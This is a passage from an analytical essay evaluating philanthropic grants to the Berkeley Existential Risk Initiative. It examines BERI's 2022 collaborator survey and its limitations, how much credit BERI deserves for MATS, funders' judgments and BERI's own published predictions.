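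BERI has continued to receive money for largely independent projects, and Moskovitz now also gives to it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In its 2026 round, the fund recommended giving BERI about $2.1 million of his money. The largest part, $1,246,000, was for the Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group that had received only $10,000 through BERI in the second half of 2022. Another $310,000 was for the Existential Risk Laboratory in Chicago. Tallinn's $380,000 for that laboratory in 2023 had gone to the University of Chicago rather than to BERI.

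The same round included $328,000 from Moskovitz in general support for BERI, slightly more than Open Philanthropy's two general grants and its 2024 intake grant combined.

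## Judging what the grants achieved

BERI was a few months old when it asked Open Philanthropy for its first grant in 2017. It warned that its results were hard to predict because it expected to spend much of its time on requests it could not foresee. It did expect the researchers it helped to feel "satisfied and supported", and it considered this "a useful proxy for success" to the extent that it trusted its choice of collaborators.

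A researcher's satisfaction is good evidence that BERI did what the researcher wanted, but much weaker evidence that the research reduced existential risk, because that depends on whom BERI chose to help.

BERI also planned to supplement its records of contractors' hours with more informative ones. It would log the requests it received and its reasons for accepting or refusing them. It would ask researchers how satisfied they were and agree on further measures with them, such as the number of hours BERI had saved them or interruptions it had prevented. It offered to track anything else funders wanted, as long as this did not take too many resources, especially researchers' time. Like the hours, these records were for funders only.

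Without those records, an outsider cannot work out how much BERI spent to save an hour of a researcher's time. If a contractor earned $40 an hour, each hour would have cost Open Philanthropy about $67, because the 2017 budget added about 67 cents for core operations to every dollar for contractors. That would be good value for an hour and a half of a senior researcher's time but poor value for ten minutes of a student's. An outsider also cannot see which requests BERI refused, which would show how carefully it chose its work.

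The figures BERI publishes mostly measure volume. On its 2026 home page, BERI reports more than 150 collaborations, 550 people supported and $33 million of programme spending since 2017. The spending averages at most about $220,000 per collaboration. (Further down the same page, BERI gives the number of research groups and projects as "over 115".) These numbers show that donors and researchers kept using BERI, but they don't measure the quality of the research.

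### The January 2022 survey

The most useful public evidence is BERI's survey of the people it had helped. BERI sent it to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and received 28 anonymous replies, all in January 2022.

On average, respondents said that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would probably not have happened without it. Another 54% would still have happened, but more slowly or with more of the respondent's own time or effort. That leaves 11%, which presumably would have gone ahead about as easily without BERI. BERI asked about the two shares in separate questions, though, so some of that 11% may come from answers that did not add up to 100%.

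BERI also reported that its involvement had made 1% of projects slower or more difficult. Only 23 people answered this question. Twenty-two said none of their projects had suffered and one said 20% had, which gives an average of 0.87%. If the five people who skipped the question had also said 20%, the average would still have been only about 4%.

BERI published ten comments on what people liked about it and four on what they disliked. None of the four was about slow or careless work. One respondent liked the "simple, straightforward help with processes that are otherwise incredibly painful or impossible". Another complained that "the advice is generally 90% good but sometimes not", and thought it would sometimes have been better to follow their own intuition. The other three comments on dislikes came from the person who had lost eligibility, someone who wished there were more of BERI, and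 someone who could not think of anything.

### How far to trust the answers

BERI ran the survey itself and chose whom to ask. It favoured people it had helped recently, and 47 of the 58 had received help in 2021. The others included people who had been particularly involved with BERI before then. A researcher whom BERI had helped only once, in 2018, was therefore unlikely to receive the survey.

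The service was also free, so researchers had no reason to weigh its benefits against its cost, and those who hoped for more help had some reason to be generous in their answers. BERI used its survey results for recruitment as well as evaluation. Its July 2023 call for applicants directed them to its "recent collaborator survey results" to see what earlier collaborators had said.

Just over half of the people BERI asked did not reply. The 35% would fall to about 17% if none of their projects had depended on BERI, and rise to about 69% if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but people with strong opinions about BERI, or a recent reason to be grateful to it, may have been more willing to answer.

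The averages can also mislead because they give every respondent's answer the same weight, however many projects the respondent had, as BERI acknowledged in a footnote. If one researcher had a single project that would not have happened without BERI, and another had nine that would all have happened anyway, the average would be 50%, although only one project in ten had depended on BERI. The method also ignores the size of projects, so a software subscription could count as much as a year of an engineer's work.

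The wording of the questions matters even more for a funder, because BERI asked what would have happened without its involvement, which included donors' money as well as its staff's help. Without BERI, a laboratory might have been unable to hire an assistant because the university was too slow or because the laboratory had no money for one. If the only obstacle was money, a direct grant to the university could have achieved the same result. The survey cannot distinguish the two cases, so it does not show how much Open Philanthropy gained by choosing BERI over the university.

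The survey also did not measure the value of the research. A project that happened only because of BERI could have produced an important result or nothing of interest, and the researcher might otherwise have done something equally good with the time.

The survey has some strengths. Anonymity made it easier to criticise an organisation that respondents still relied on, although some may have worried that BERI would recognise them from their comments. BERI published the complaints, the 20% answer and the footnote about weighting, though it could have left them out. It omitted only one comment entirely, because it could not anonymise it. The results are also not especially flattering, since respondents thought most of their projects would have happened anyway.

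The 54% is probably more reliable than the 35%. Researchers who have dealt with a university purchasing office can judge fairly well whether BERI was quicker. It is much harder for them to know whether, without BERI, they would have abandoned a project or found another way. Even a respondent who called BERI "pretty essential" for setting up an organisation was not sure that it would have been impossible otherwise.

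The survey also doesn't cover most of Open Philanthropy's funding, because about four fifths of its known grants to BERI, by value, came after January 2022. These include the funding for the computing cluster and nearly all the funding for MATS. The survey is therefore better evidence about BERI when it was a small service for 14 collaborations than about the larger organisation it became.

### How much credit BERI deserves for MATS

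MATS has some of the most visible results of anything Open Philanthropy funded through BERI. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy said MATS was training more than 100 aspiring AI safety researchers a year, and that a recent graduate had won a best paper award at a leading AI conference. It also said graduates of MATS and similar programmes had contributed to interpretability, evaluations and research on loss of control, the risk that people become unable to direct or stop AI systems.

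These results are encouraging, but one graduate's award is weak evidence of how the others fared. MATS also selects its participants, and some of them would probably have become AI safety researchers without it. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better idea of the programme's effect.

BERI's part in those results is smaller still. MATS was already independent in 2024, so the figure of more than 100 a year is for a programme that BERI no longer sponsored. Open Philanthropy did not name the prizewinner or say when they took part. Even if BERI was the sponsor at the time, the mentor and the programme's organisers would have contributed much more to the research than BERI did by handling accounts and contracts.

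The value of BERI's help depends on how easily MATS could have found another sponsor. If the search had delayed a cohort by three months, BERI's contribution would be those three months plus the organisers' time. If no other charity had been willing, BERI could take some credit for everything that followed.

BERI was probably hardest to replace in the first two rounds. AI Safety Support later received a large share of the MATS funding, so MATS had an alternative by November 2022. But AI Safety Support spent only about $170,000 in 2021, and BERI received just over $1 million in April 2022 for the second cohort alone. A programme of that size would have been a big step for AI Safety Support, whereas BERI had been spending more than $2 million a year.

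Open Philanthropy also shares the credit for BERI's results with other funders. It had provided about a fifth of the roughly $17 million that BERI had received by July 2022, or a little over a quarter excluding Tallinn's $5 million for BERI's early grants programme. These fractions don't measure its share of the credit, which depends on what would have happened without its grants. If Tallinn would have paid for a project anyway, Open Philanthropy's money made little difference to it. But Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, made when BERI had few other donors, may have mattered much more than its size suggests.

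### What funders and outsiders have concluded

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published a full evaluation of BERI. Its grant notices give the purpose of the money and usually mention earlier grants, but they rarely describe what those grants achieved. The notice for the November 2019 grant for CHAI mentions two earlier grants without describing any results. BERI's staff reviewed that notice before publication, which helps to make it accurate but is not an independent assessment. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative AI Risk Management Frameworks 2024* (2024) also gives no account of what the previous grants for AI standards produced.

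Open Philanthropy probably knows more about what the grants achieved than it has published. In its review of 2024, it said its grantmaking staff practise making predictions about the main outcomes of grants they approve, and then track them. If they did this for the BERI grants, they may have a record of what they expected from the engineers or the cluster and whether they got it. BERI had also offered them its private records.

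The renewals might therefore reflect good results that outsiders cannot see. But Open Philanthropy could also have renewed its support because it thought highly of Russell's research or of the MATS mentors, and found BERI an adequate way to pay for the work. Once a funder has a working arrangement with a charity, reusing it is often easier than setting up another. The end of funding can be just as misleading about a grant's results. BERI stopped receiving new Open Philanthropy grants for MATS after the programme had grown enough to become a charity itself, which was not a sign of failure.

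General support is better evidence of a funder's opinion of BERI, because it is not tied to a particular research group. Open Philanthropy made its second general grant a third smaller than its first and did not explain the amount. It may have become less enthusiastic, or thought BERI could raise more from others. Its grant for the 2024 intake was a clearer sign of confidence in BERI's choice of collaborators, because it paid for BERI to accept more of them.

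Support from other donors is some evidence in BERI's favor, but not all of those donors are independent of BERI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has repeatedly recommended grants to BERI, took over grantmaking that BERI used to do. It started in 2019 with about $2 million that BERI had received from Jaan Tallinn. The fund's recommenders may have known BERI's work unusually well, but they were also less independent of it than an outside evaluator.

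Outside assessments are scarce. Timelines Wiki's history of BERI, which runs to 2018, relies mainly on BERI's own blog and reports because there was so little external coverage. At the end of 2021, a donor who regularly reviewed AI safety charities considered BERI a promising way to support university research. The donor gave to the Long-Term Future Fund that year and said BERI would probably have been the second choice, but warned of many conflicts of interest.

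That is a favourable opinion from someone who had compared BERI with many other organisations, but it rested mainly on public information and a few questions by email. The reviewer usually judged organisations by their research papers, which works badly for BERI because it helps other people write papers and does not insist on being acknowledged. The reviewer also had the impression that BERI seldom refused a request from a group it had accepted. If so, a donor's opinion of BERI should depend largely on the groups it supports.

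### BERI's predictions

BERI ended its annual reports for 2020 and 2021 with predictions about its own activities in the following year. In January 2024, it published a list of goals as well as predictions, to make itself more accountable (BERI 2024). An organisation can reasonably set a goal it expects to miss, whereas its predictions test how well it understands its own prospects. Accurate predictions could show that BERI planned well, but not that the research it supported was valuable.

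An annual report for 2024 would be the natural place to check the 2024 lists, but BERI's *Transparency* page had none when BERI updated its donor list in July 2025. The page included annual reports and audited accounts for 2020 to 2023, but an audit doesn't measure the value of what the money bought.

Some of BERI's expectations from 2017 came true. It had said it would support the Future of Humanity Institute as well as CHAI, and it did. It worked only on AI safety at the time but thought it might expand to other existential risks. It later supported Esvelt's biosecurity research at MIT.

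In 2017, BERI wanted to hire engineers and other staff for CHAI to help develop "AI virtual assistant software" and carry out related research. It is unclear what happened to this plan. A working assistant would have been easy to check, but Open Philanthropy did not mention one when it renewed the funding in November 2019. CHAI may have changed its plans for good reasons.

BERI's finances and workload also depended heavily on grants it could not count on when it made its plans. At the end of 2021, it planned to spend about $2 million the following year. Open Philanthropy alone then recommended about $5 million to BERI in 2022, more than $3 million of it for the second and third MATS cohorts. Some of this was for later years, so BERI may not have spent much more than it planned.
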